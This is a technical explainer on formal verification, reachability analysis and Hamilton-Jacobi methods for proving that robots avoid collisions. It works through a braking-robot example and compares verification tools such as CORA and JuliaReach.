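# Formal verification and reachability analysis for safe robot navigation: what they guarantee, what they assume and what they cost

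## What does it mean to guarantee that a robot will not collide?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for programs and digital circuits, where a fault may occur in only one of an enormous number of possible executions. Much of it uses reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can reach from given starting points under all possible inputs. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) traces the automated form of this analysis to work on discrete systems in the early 1980s. Researchers extended it in the 1990s to systems that change continuously, as a moving robot does, and released the first tools for nontrivial continuous motion in the early 2000s.

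A robot that navigates among obstacles is usually required never to hit anything. Interest in proving this has grown as neural networks have taken over more of the navigation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the familiar complaints that these learned controllers are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and can be misled by small malicious changes to their inputs. But the problem is older than neural networks, and a very simple robot can illustrate it.

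### A robot, a wall and a braking distance

Take a robot that drives straight toward a wall at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Two numbers describe it at any moment, the gap *g* between robot and wall and the speed *v* at which the robot approaches. Together they are its state, and because there are two of them the state dimension is two. The controller chooses the control input *u*, here an acceleration anywhere between −1 and 1 m/s². The dynamics model is the pair of equations that tie these quantities together:

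rate of change of *g* = −*v*

rate of change of *v* = *u* + *d*

The last symbol, *d*, is the disturbance, which stands for whatever the model does not predict, such as a slope or a slippery patch of floor. The usual assumption is that it stays within a known bound, but we set it to zero for now. The failure set contains the states that count as a collision, here those with *g* below zero. Engineers normally subtract a safety margin from the measured distance first, so *g* = 0 means that the margin is used up, not that the robot has hit the wall.

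Braking at full strength *a* from speed *v*, this robot needs a time *v*/*a* and a distance *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, as Fraichard (2007) works out for a robot of the same kind in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*. With the numbers above, that is 1.5 seconds and 1.125 metres. If the robot is 0.9 metres from the wall and still moving at 1.5 m/s, braking can no longer prevent a collision. Even at full strength from that instant, the robot reaches the wall 0.83 seconds later at 0.67 m/s, and any gentler braking makes the impact worse. A check based only on distance would not detect the problem, because the robot has not yet collided.

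Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines it as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The safe set contains every state that is neither an inevitable collision state nor in the failure set. From any state in the safe set, some choice of control keeps the robot out of the failure set. In the wall example, a robot that is stationary or backing away is in the safe set exactly when *g* is at least zero, and an approaching robot is in it exactly when *g* is at least *v*²/2. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same boundary, which is a parabola on a plot of gap against speed. At a gap of 0.9 metres, a robot approaching at 1.3 m/s is therefore safe, but one approaching at 1.4 m/s cannot avoid a collision. A threshold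 on distance alone guarantees safety only if it is wide enough for the highest speed the robot ever reaches.

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot needs 0.28 metres to stop at half the speed and 4.5 metres at double the speed. In more than one dimension, one can also no longer work out the shape of the safe set by hand. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, points out that a robot moving in two dimensions can swerve around a small obstacle, which shrinks the region of inevitable collision. He also imagines a small aeroplane inside a cave of winding corridors. Even with plenty of air around it, the plane may have no manoeuvre left that avoids the rock. In that case the whole cave belongs to the region, as does any part of the sky from which the plane cannot avoid entering the cave.

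Obstacles that move make matters worse. Suppose a trolley rolls toward the robot at a steady 1 m/s. Stopping no longer helps, since the trolley keeps coming, and the robot has to brake and then reverse until it matches the trolley's speed. Fraichard's formula for the distance this takes is (*v* + *v*ᵦ)²/(2*a*), where *v*ᵦ is the speed of the obstacle, and it gives 3.125 metres, nearly three times the figure for the wall. (It also presumes that there is free floor behind the robot.)

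The guarantee also depends on how far ahead the robot checks. A planner that checks only the next half second would accept the state at 0.9 metres, where a collision is already unavoidable, because after half a second of braking the robot is still about 0.28 metres from the obstacle. Fraichard concludes that in general a robot should reason over an unlimited time horizon, but that among stationary obstacles it only needs to look ahead by its stopping time, which is 1.5 seconds for this robot.

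### What a guarantee asserts

A guarantee of collision avoidance is a conditional statement. If the assumptions hold, then for every allowed start, every disturbance within its bound and every moment up to the time horizon, the state lies outside the failure set. In symbols, with *X*₀ for the set of allowed starts, *D* for the allowed disturbances, *T* for the horizon and *F* for the failure set:

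for all *x*(0) in *X*₀, all *d* with values in *D*, and all *t* from 0 to *T*: *x*(*t*) is not in *F*.

This claim is about a robot with a particular controller, and it is stronger than saying that the robot starts in the safe set. Being in the safe set means only that some way of driving avoids the collision. A robot two metres from the wall is in the safe set, but it will still hit the wall if its controller never brakes.

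A small example shows how one argument can cover infinitely many cases. A controller holds the robot's speed *v* at 1.5 m/s until the gap *g* has closed to 1.2 metres, then brakes fully, at 1 m/s², until the robot stops. During braking, *g* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v*²/2 shrinks at the rate *v* times the braking strength, which is also *v*. The difference *g* − *v*²/2 therefore keeps the value it had when braking began, 1.2 − 1.125 = 0.075. Since *v*²/2 is never negative, *g* never falls below 7.5 centimetres. This proof covers every starting distance of 1.2 metres or more, so none of them has to be tested.

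The guarantee also holds only under its assumptions. If the disturbance can reduce braking by up to a fifth, as a wet floor might, the worst-case stopping distance becomes 2.25/1.6, or about 1.41 metres, and a robot that starts to brake 1.2 metres from the wall can hit it at 0.57 m/s. The earlier argument is still valid, but its premise of full braking no longer holds, so the engineer must either move the braking point back to 1.41 metres or show that the floor stays dry. A rule for a real robot must also allow for reaction time and moving obstacles, and proofs exist for such rules too.

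An engineer who tests the robot by driving it at the wall a thousand times on a dry floor learns what happened in those thousand cases, but cannot infer from them what would happen in all the others. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, make the traditional point that tests and simulations can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. A proof can also treat the top speed as a symbol and cover all its values at once, whereas a test has to fix it at a number such as 2 m/s.

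A robot's clean safety record can be misleading. Fraichard illustrates this with robots that had worked among crowds, including the museum guides Rhino and Minerva and an automated wheelchair called MAid, which its developers tested in a railway station concourse. All had run for a significant time without noticeable collision problems. Yet the guides' collision avoidance treated moving people as stationary objects, and the wheelchair, which did account for people's motion, ignored collisions beyond a fixed time horizon. Each could in principle drive into a state where a collision was unavoidable. Fraichard conjectures that the people avoided the robots, and that the record might have been different among blind people. He admits that this is provocative, and he has no experiment to support it. Even if he is wrong about these machines, a trial can depend on helpful pedestrians without anyone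 having to say so, whereas a proof that relied on them would have to list them among its assumptions.

Testing also has an advantage over proof, because it uses the actual robot, with its worn brakes, on its actual floor, while a proof covers only a model of them. Mitsch and colleagues state that verification can show the absence of bugs in the model but cannot show that the model is realistic, so they treat testing and proof as complements. An engineer who has proved that the robot stops in 1.125 metres should still measure its stopping distance.

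### When the answer is "unknown"

The braking argument worked because someone found a quantity that stays constant. Usually no one can find such a quantity, and a computer has to work out where the robot can go. Ideally, it would compute the reachable set, which contains all states the robot could be in at a given time, over every allowed start, input and disturbance. Althoff and colleagues note that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If this larger set does not overlap the failure set, the true one doesn't either, and the proof is complete.

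The same robot shows how the extra size of the computed set can make a proof fail. Suppose a program divides the braking manoeuvre into half-second steps and conservatively assumes that, throughout each step, the robot keeps the speed it had at the start of that step. The speeds are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s, so the distances add up to 1.5 metres. If the robot starts braking 1.2 metres from the wall, the computed set extends 0.3 metres into the wall, although the real robot stops 7.5 centimetres short of it, as shown earlier. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the program computes a distance of 1.1625 metres for the same robot, so the set no longer touches the wall and the proof succeeds.

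When an over-approximation overlaps the failure set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the approximation added and the robot cannot reach. Proving that a collision is possible requires a specific starting state and disturbance that lead to one in the model. Searching for such a counterexample is called falsification, and failing to find one does not prove that the robot is safe.

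A method is sound if, within its model, it never declares an unsafe system safe. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. The half-second program and the one with finer steps are both sound, but they differ in conservatism, which is the safe behaviour that a sound method forbids because its sets or assumptions are broader than necessary. The half-second program approves only braking points at least 1.5 metres from the wall, although 1.125 metres would be enough, so a robot that obeyed it would have to slow down earlier than it needs to. This hardly matters in a wide hall, but in a narrow or crowded building the extra margin can mean that the robot isn't allowed through a gap.

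### Safety and liveness

The most conservative robot never moves. It is trivially safe among stationary obstacles but useless, so the theory separates two kinds of requirement, which Lamport (1977) named in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, a paper on concurrent programs. A safety property requires that something never happens, for instance that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that the program finishes. In navigation, avoiding collisions is a safety property and reaching the goal is a liveness property. Reaching the goal within ten minutes, however, is a safety property, because a robot that has not arrived when the ten minutes are up has definitely violated it.

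Mitsch and colleagues observe that it is easy to build a controller that is safe or one that is live, meaning that it gets the robot to its goal, but difficult to build one that is both. A robot that drives at full speed toward its goal and ignores every obstacle, for example, is live but not safe. They find that liveness is usually much harder to prove than safety. An obstacle that can move freely can block the robot's path, wait for it to choose another and then block that one. No controller can guarantee arrival under those conditions, so a proof of liveness has to assume limits on what the obstacles do, for example that they block the way only for a limited time. A safety proof can often assume much less, perhaps only an upper limit on the obstacles' speed, if it uses a weaker definition of safety that permits collisions in which something runs into a stationary robot. A robot with a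 valid safety proof may therefore stand still for a long time without reaching its goal.

Researchers prove robots safe mainly with three families of methods. Set propagation starts from all the allowed initial states at once and computes, for each time step, a set that contains everywhere the robot could be. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backward from the failure set, treating the disturbance as an opponent, and produces a value function whose sign shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision from a given state. Logical deduction uses rules of inference to prove from the equations of motion that the robot will not collide, much as in the argument about *g* − *v*²/2, with a theorem prover checking each step.

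## How can a computer enclose every path a robot might take?

Set propagation works like an ordinary simulation of the braking robot, except that each step advances a whole set of gaps and speeds instead of a single gap and speed, and the program checks every set against the failure set. Such a set usually has infinitely many members, so the computer has to describe it with a finite list of numbers. Much of the research concerns how to choose that description, because each step can make the list longer or the set larger than necessary, and there may be thousands of steps.

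### Two steps of a braking robot

Suppose the robot brakes at 1 m/s² while a disturbance *d* changes its acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² either way. If *d* keeps one value throughout each half-second step, a step changes the gap *g* and the speed *v* as follows:

new *g* = *g* − 0.5*v* + 0.125 − 0.125*d*

new *v* = *v* − 0.5 + 0.5*d*

So a step consists of a linear map, which turns (*g*, *v*) into (*g* − 0.5*v*, *v*), a fixed shift of (0.125, −0.5) due to the brakes, and a contribution from the disturbance. Any state in the set may meet any disturbance, so the program has to add every member of one set to every member of the other. This operation is the Minkowski sum, written ⊕. With *M* for the linear map, *b* for the shift and *W* for the set of disturbance contributions, the procedure is

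*X*ₖ₊₁ = *M* *X*ₖ ⊕ *b* ⊕ *W*.

Zonotopes are a popular way to describe the sets. A zonotope has a centre *c* and a list of vectors *h*₁, …, *h*ₚ called generators. It contains every point *c* + α₁*h*₁ + … + αₚ*h*ₚ where each α is between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, it is a polygon symmetric about its centre. A rectangle, for example, needs two generators.

Zonotopes suit this procedure because both operations are exact and cheap on them. To apply a linear map, the program multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. To form a Minkowski sum, it adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. If the robot starts about 2 metres from the wall at about 1.5 m/s, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each number, the first two steps give these sets:

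| Time | Centre (gap, speed) | Generators | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (2.0, 1.5) | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 1.9 to 2.1 m |
| 0.5 s | (1.375, 1.0) | (0.1, 0), (−0.05, 0.1), (−0.025, 0.1) | 1.2 to 1.55 m |
| 1 s | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1), (−0.075, 0.1), (−0.025, 0.1) | 0.7 to 1.3 m |

The generator (0, 0.1) represents uncertainty about the initial speed. After half a second it becomes (−0.05, 0.1), because a robot moving 0.1 m/s faster ends up 5 centimetres closer to the wall. The last generator in the list, (−0.025, 0.1), is new and represents the disturbance. To find the smallest possible gap, the program subtracts the absolute value of each generator's first entry from the centre's gap. After one second this gives 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.7 metres, so the set is clear of the wall.

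Other shapes do worse on at least one of the two operations. The Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is not generally an ellipsoid, and a linear map can turn a box into a shape that is not a box. General polytopes, which are flat-sided bodies in any number of dimensions, remain polytopes under both operations but become very complicated. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) gives a formula for how many corners such a body can have. For five state variables and about a hundred steps, the number exceeds 700 million. A zonotope that gains five generators at every step could be described with only about 2,500 numbers.

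Antoine Girard proposed zonotopes for this purpose in 2005. *A Reachability Algorithm Using Zonotopes*, a documentation page for the open-source verification tool JuliaReach, gives his full algorithm in a few dozen lines of code. In 2007, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss extended the approach to systems whose matrix is known only within bounds, in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*. They computed reachable sets in up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds.

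### The wrapping effect

Boxes are simpler than zonotopes, and in the braking example they would have given the same range of gaps. If the program had replaced the set at 0.5 seconds with the smallest box around it, it would still have found gaps between 0.7 and 1.3 metres at one second. This is because a higher speed always leads to a smaller gap, so the worst corner of the box is a state that the robot can reach. Systems with this kind of consistent effect are called monotone, and Althoff and colleagues note in their survey that bounds for such systems are particularly easy to compute.

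Rotation, however, can make an enclosing box larger than the shape inside it. If a square with sides of length 1 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2, or about 1.41. If the program continues from that box and repeats the process, the sides double every two steps and are 32 times their original length after ten, although the real square has not grown. This accumulation of error, in which each step encloses the excess from earlier steps, is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it here because the program can rotate the generators exactly.

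Smaller time steps do not reduce the wrapping effect and can make it worse. In one example from JuliaReach's documentation, a system's state circles the origin at 4 radians per second while spiralling inward. Without disturbances, any square of starting states shrinks to about a seventh of its width in two seconds. A program that put an upright box around it after every 45-degree turn would end up with a box 4.5 times as wide as the original square. If the program did this after each of the documentation's hundred 0.02-second steps, the final box would be about 220 times as wide as the original square.

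Zonotopes have a milder form of the problem because their lists of generators grow. In the braking example, the number of generators rises from two to three to four. Each step multiplies every generator by the matrix, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Programs therefore limit the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators divided by the state dimension. When the order gets too high, they enclose the zonotope in one with fewer generators. *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, by Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, compares ways of keeping that enclosure tight.

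A simple reduction puts a box around some of the generators. In the last row of the table, the generators (−0.075, 0.1) and (−0.025, 0.1) fit inside a box with generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2). The list already contains another (0.1, 0), which merges with the box's first generator into (0.2, 0), leaving three generators instead of four. The range of gaps stays the same, but the area of the set grows by 78%. The larger set includes a gap of 0.7 metres at a speed of 0.4 m/s, although the real robot can only be that close if it is still moving at 0.8 m/s. Later steps carry these impossible states forward.

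For linear systems whose equations stay the same over time, Le Guernic, Girard and Maler found a way around this. After *k* steps, the reachable set (leaving out the fixed shift) is

*M*ᵏ*X*₀ ⊕ *W* ⊕ *MW* ⊕ … ⊕ *M*ᵏ⁻¹*W*.

At each step, their algorithm multiplies only the latest images of the starting set and the disturbance set by *M*, rather than this whole growing sum. Neither image gets more complicated. The algorithm then adds the disturbance image to a running total that it never multiplies again. The work now grows only in proportion to the number of steps, with no added conservatism. The regrouping requires *M* to be the same at every step, so it does not apply directly to a robot that turns.

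### What happens between the steps

The sets in the table describe single instants, and a robot can collide between them. Suppose a robot is 10 centimetres from a wall and approaching it at 0.5 m/s. It brakes at 1 m/s² and then backs away with the same acceleration. A program that checks once per second finds a gap of 10 centimetres both at the start and one second later. But the robot needed 12.5 centimetres to stop, so it hit the wall between the two checks.

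A sound method makes its first set cover the whole first time interval. The program forms the smallest convex set that contains both the starting set and its image one step later, then enlarges it to cover paths that curve outside it. For a constant acceleration *a* and a step of length τ, the path departs from the straight line by at most *a*τ²/8. In this example that is 12.5 centimetres, exactly the distance that the check missed, and it falls to 1.25 millimetres with steps of a tenth of a second. The enlargement also covers disturbances that vary within a step, which the braking example left out. The usual recurrence then produces sets that cover each later interval. Without order reduction, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to the step length, according to the survey by Althoff and colleagues.

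Verifying a system over whole time intervals can take much longer than verifying it only at separate instants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. One problem is a vibrating beam with 2,000 state variables and a load that varies arbitrarily within known limits. JuliaReach took 6.5 seconds to verify the beam at separate instants but 869 seconds to verify it at all times, using steps about a thousand times shorter. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, verified it at all times in 68 seconds, so much of the extra time depends on the algorithm.

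Rounding leaves a smaller gap in the proof. Computers normally keep about 16 digits of each number, and a rounding error can move the edge of a computed set inward, leaving out states that the robot can reach. Interval arithmetic prevents this by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number and always rounding them outward. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), which covers nonlinear systems, describes such safeguards for the tools JuliaReach, Ariadne and DynIbex but mentions none in its description of CORA. Rounding errors are tiny compared with a safety margin of a few centimetres, so they matter more for the strictness of the proof than for the robot.

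Counterexamples need similar care. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers neural network controllers, explains that CORA first searches for a violation with random simulations. If it finds one, it recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because a simulation is only approximate.

### Robots that turn

The linear map was exact because the robot drove in a straight line. A robot with heading θ moves forward at *v* cos θ, which is not a linear function of its state. The usual remedy is to replace the true equations with linear ones and add a bound on the error, called the remainder. For example, a robot might drive at 1.5 m/s with a heading within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of straight ahead. Near θ = 0, the best linear approximation to cos θ is 1, which is wrong by at most θ²/2, or 0.005. The forward speed is therefore at most 0.0075 m/s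 below 1.5 m/s. The program adds this range of error to the model as another disturbance, and the resulting linear system contains every motion of the original.

The remainder grows with the square of the uncertainty. If the heading may be off by 0.5 radians, the bound on the error in forward speed rises 25-fold, to 0.19 m/s. A larger remainder makes the next set larger, which makes the next remainder larger. Unless the robot's own dynamics bring its possible paths back together, the computed set can grow without bound.

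The program can split the set. Five ranges of headings, each extending 0.1 radians either side of its centre, cover the same uncertainty and bring the remainder back down to 0.0075 m/s. The program must then propagate five sets instead of one. Splitting four variables this way would produce 625 sets, which is one reason computation grows so quickly with state dimension.

The other response is to use sets that can be curved. Suppose the robot's heading is fixed but unknown within 0.5 radians. After one second of driving, it must be somewhere on an arc 1.5 metres from where it started. A zonotope is convex, so if it contains both ends of the arc, it also contains the straight line between them, whose midpoint is 18 centimetres from the nearest place the robot could be. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the factors α. With a single factor, the formula (1.5 − 0.1875α², 0.75α)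 follows the arc to within about 3 centimetres, and a small remainder covers the difference. However, the computation needed for squaring operations on such sets grows with the fourth power of the state dimension.

Taylor models, which Makino and Berz developed, are just as expressive. They consist of a polynomial plus an interval, and tools typically use them to approximate the solution of the equations rather than the equations themselves. The difficulty is proving that the interval is wide enough. Suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, and a program must enclose it for the first 0.1 seconds. The program tries the polynomial 1 + *t* with an error between 0 and 0.01. At any time *t*, *x* equals 1 plus the integral of *x* from 0 to *t*. Putting the trial enclosure into that integral gives 1 + *t* plus an error between 0 and 0.006. This result lies inside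 the trial enclosure, which proves that the true solution does too. A trial error of 0 to 0.005 would have produced 0 to 0.0055, which does not fit, and the program would have had to try a wider interval or a shorter time step.

JuliaReach uses this check for nonlinear systems. Flow\*, a library built on Taylor models, serves the same purpose in CROWN-Reach, one of the tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare on robots and vehicles with neural network controllers. The polynomial is a function of both time and the starting state, so one Taylor model covers a whole time interval.

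The choice of set can greatly affect how long the computation takes. On a problem from Geretti and colleagues with two coupled oscillators and five state variables, CORA took 571 seconds. Its developers had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and add two artificial boundaries to keep the computed set from growing too large. JuliaReach's Taylor models took 0.4 seconds without any splitting. In another problem, a chemical model with seven variables, the developers widened the starting set tenfold. DynIbex's time rose from 12 seconds to about half an hour, and it had to split the set 64 times, while JuliaReach's time hardly changed. These systems are not robots, and the developers tune their tools by hand for each problem, so the ratios are not a general ranking.

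### Switching between modes

A third step of the braking example would raise a different problem, because some of the robots in the set have stopped by 1.5 seconds. Braking does not make a stopped robot reverse, so its equations change at the moment it stops. A robot's equations also change when its controller switches from cruising to braking at a certain distance from the wall. Systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode are called hybrid systems.

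The program must find the part of the set that has reached the switching condition and continue it under the new equations. Finding that part requires an intersection, which for a zonotope and another set is generally not a zonotope. The program must therefore either enclose the intersection in a larger zonotope or use a more elaborate shape. Verification also takes longer when the time of the switch is uncertain. In the linear-systems competition, CORA took 11 seconds to verify a spacecraft that aborts its approach to a target at exactly 120 minutes, and 239 seconds when the abort could come at any time in the first 240 minutes.

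### What the tools could verify in 2026

For linear systems, the tools now handle very large models. Althoff and colleagues report that CORA verified a model of heat spreading through a block, with 125,000 state variables, in about 20 minutes, though no tool produced a result for the version with a million. The heat model has no disturbances. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) mentions an earlier technique that handled a billion variables but not inputs that vary arbitrarily over time. A set of randomly generated problems is a better test of everyday use, because the tools' developers had never seen them and could not tune for them. CORA solved the largest of these, with 5,000 state variables and five uncertain inputs, in 27 seconds.

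Robots that steer are harder to verify, and the most relevant test is a car following a planned path through traffic. The car's model has five state variables (steering angle, heading, speed and two for position), and the reference path its controller tracks adds another five. The tools had to show that the car stays on the road and hits nothing despite disturbances to its steering and acceleration. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573, and the other three tools in the competition gave no result. JuliaReach solved an easier problem than the one set, because it cannot yet handle disturbances that change over time and treated them as unknown constants. The benchmark also assumes that the car measures each of its position coordinates to within 2 millimetres, much more accurately than most cars can.

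## How does Hamilton-Jacobi analysis find the states from which a collision can still be avoided?

Set propagation computes where a given controller will take the robot. If the computed set touches an obstacle, the result does not show whether a different controller could have kept the robot safe. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backward from the failure set to find every state from which the worst disturbance can force a collision, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) gave the method its standard form in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They trace its roots to Rufus Isaacs, who calculated the positions from which a pursuer can catch an evader.

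### A game between control and disturbance

The analysis treats navigation as a game in which one player chooses the control and the other chooses the disturbance. Scoring the game requires a clearance function ℓ(*x*), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. It is usually the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle's surface, with a minus sign if the robot is inside the obstacle. For the robot driving at a wall, ℓ is the gap *g*.

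The score is the smallest clearance at any moment up to the horizon *T*. The control player tries to make it as large as possible and the disturbance player tries to make it as small as possible. The value function *V*(*x*, *T*) is the score when both play perfectly from state *x*:

*V*(*x*, *T*) = min over disturbances, max over controls, of the smallest ℓ(*x*(*t*)) for *t* from 0 to *T*.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1.5 m/s, with no disturbance. If it brakes at once, which is its best move, it stops 0.875 metres from the wall, so *V* is 0.875 for any horizon of at least 1.5 seconds. If it starts 0.9 metres away instead, *V* is −0.225, because it needs another 22.5 centimetres to stop. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that a graded score like this one makes it possible to answer the yes-or-no question of safety by solving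 a differential equation.

A state is safe if its value is positive. The states with negative values form the backward reachable tube, from which the robot cannot avoid the failure set within the horizon if the disturbance is at its worst. Papers differ on whether states where *V* is zero are safe. Here they count as safe, as they do for Derajić, because a robot that stops at *g* = 0 has no margin left but has not entered the failure set.

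This detail hardly matters on a real robot, but it has led to mistakes in theorems. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show that the 2005 theorem, which counts zero as unsafe, lacks a condition on the disturbance. In their counterexample, a vehicle moves steadily toward an obstacle that is a single point. The vehicle can steer sideways at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance pushes it left or right at a speed of exactly 1. The value is zero, yet the vehicle can always miss the point, because the disturbance can never hold it exactly on course. The theorem therefore labels a safe state unsafe, which is less dangerous than labeling an unsafe state safe. This error cannot occur when the disturbance enters the equations linearly and can take every value between its extremes, as it does for the braking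 robot.

The backward reachable tube covers collisions at any time up to the horizon. The backward reachable set covers only those at the final instant, so it could miss a robot that drives into a thin obstacle and out the other side before then. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by letting the disturbance player freeze the motion at any moment, including while the robot is inside the obstacle.

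The outcome also depends on what each player knows. Under the usual rule, the disturbance may respond to the control applied at that moment, but not to later ones. Although real wind does not react to a robot's motors, Bansal and colleagues point out that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for the chosen control. The rule gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which can only enlarge the tube. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the rule also lets the disturbance jump between values at any time, which may be far too pessimistic when the unknown quantity is constant, such as the weight of a load.

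### From one instant to an equation

The equation for *V* comes from splitting a run into its first instant and the rest. Take *V* for a horizon *T* as given, and lengthen the horizon by a short time δ. The smallest clearance over the whole run is then the smaller of two numbers, namely the clearance now and the best score obtainable in the remaining *T* seconds from wherever the robot is after δ. This is the dynamic programming principle:

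*V*(*x*, *T* + δ) ≈ min{ ℓ(*x*), max over *u*, min over *d*, of *V*(*x* + δ*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), *T*) }.

Here *f* is the dynamics model, which gives the rate of change of the state. During the time δ the state moves by δ*f*, so *V* changes by about δ∇*V*·*f*. The gradient ∇*V* lists how steeply *V* rises with each state variable. The best rate of change that the control player can secure is called the Hamiltonian:

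*H* = max over *u*, min over *d*, of ∇*V*·*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

With this abbreviation, the second number in the minimum is *V*(*x*, *T*) + δ*H*. Subtracting *V*(*x*, *T* + δ) from both sides gives

min{ ℓ(*x*) − *V*(*x*, *T* + δ), *V*(*x*, *T*) − *V*(*x*, *T* + δ) + δ*H* } ≈ 0.

The smaller of two numbers is zero exactly when neither is negative and at least one is zero. Dividing the second by δ therefore changes nothing, and as δ shrinks to zero the result is

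min{ ℓ(*x*) − *V*, *H* − ∂*V*/∂*T* } = 0, with *V* = ℓ at *T* = 0.

This is a variational inequality. Its first term cannot be negative, so *V* never exceeds the present clearance. That term is zero where the clearance is smallest now, for example when the robot is backing away from the wall. Where the smallest clearance is still to come, the second term is zero and *V* changes with the horizon at the rate *H*. Computing *H* requires only the best control and the worst disturbance at a single instant, which is much easier than optimising over entire histories.

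### The braking robot by hand

For the braking robot, ∇*V*·*f* equals −*v* times ∂*V*/∂*g* plus (*u* + *d*) times ∂*V*/∂*v*. If *V* falls as the speed rises, the best control is therefore full braking, *u* = −1. Without a disturbance, an approaching robot has the value

*V* = *g* − *vT* + *T*²/2

until *T* reaches the stopping time, and *V* = *g* − *v*²/2 for all longer horizons. The second formula is easy to check. It rises by 1 for each metre of gap and falls by *v* for each m/s of speed, so with full braking *H* = −*v* + *v* = 0. It no longer changes with *T* either, so the second term of the equation is zero. The first term is *v*²/2, which is positive, so the equation holds.

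At 1.5 m/s, the tube contains all gaps below 0.625 metres for a horizon of half a second, below 1 metre for one second and below 1.125 metres for 1.5 seconds. The tube doesn't grow for longer horizons, so the safe set for an unlimited horizon is *g* ≥ *v*²/2, as found earlier. Its value function, *g* − *v*²/2, is the quantity that stayed constant in the proof about the robot that braked at 1.2 metres.

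If the disturbance can remove up to 0.2 m/s² of braking, the old formula gives *H* = −0.2*v* and no longer satisfies the equation. The formula *V* = *g* − *v*²/1.6 does satisfy it. This value falls by *v*/0.8 for each m/s of speed, and the robot still has at least 0.8 m/s² of braking, so *H* is again zero. At 1.5 m/s, the new formula gives a smallest safe gap of 1.41 metres, which is the stopping distance on the wet floor.

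### Creases in the value function

Few problems can be solved by hand like this, and *V* often has creases where it has no gradient. For example, suppose a drone flies toward a pillar at a fixed 1.5 m/s, can move sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, and collides if its centre comes within 0.5 metres of the pillar's centre. The drone should dodge toward whichever side of the pillar it is already on. Directly in front of the pillar, both directions are equally good, and *V* has a valley there, rising by 0.95 metres for each metre to either side. The tube consists of the disc around the pillar and a wedge in front of it, whose tip is 1.58 metres from the pillar's centre. In *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, Mitchell (2004) tests his program on this kind of shape, which he calls the ice-cream cone.

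If the equation only has to hold away from the creases, it may have many solutions. For example, the distance to the nearest wall of a corridor is zero at both walls and has a slope of 1 or −1 in between, with a single ridge in the middle, but the same is true of a sawtooth with any number of teeth. Mathematicians single out one solution by adding a small smoothing term to the equation and letting it shrink to zero. The limit is called the viscosity solution because the term resembles the one for internal friction in a fluid. It is the distance to the nearest wall in the corridor example and the value function in the game.

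### Solving the equation on a grid

For most robots a computer has to approximate *V*. The standard method, as Derajić describes it, stores a value at every node of a grid laid over the state space:

1. Set the value at each node to the clearance ℓ.
2. Estimate the gradient at each node from the values at neighbouring nodes.
3. Find the best control and the worst disturbance for that gradient, which gives *H*, and add *H* times the time step to the value.
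4. If the result is larger than ℓ, replace it with ℓ.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has covered the horizon. For an unlimited horizon, it continues until the values stop changing.

In the braking example without disturbance, suppose the nodes are 0.1 m/s apart in speed and each time step is 0.05 seconds. At a gap of 1 metre and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the value *V* starts at 1. *V* does not yet depend on speed, so *H* is −1.5 and the first step lowers *V* to 0.925. At the neighbouring node, where the speed is 1.4 m/s, *V* drops only to 0.93. From this difference, the program estimates that *V* falls by 0.05 for each additional m/s of speed. Braking therefore now raises *H* to −1.45, and the second step lowers *V* to 0.8525.

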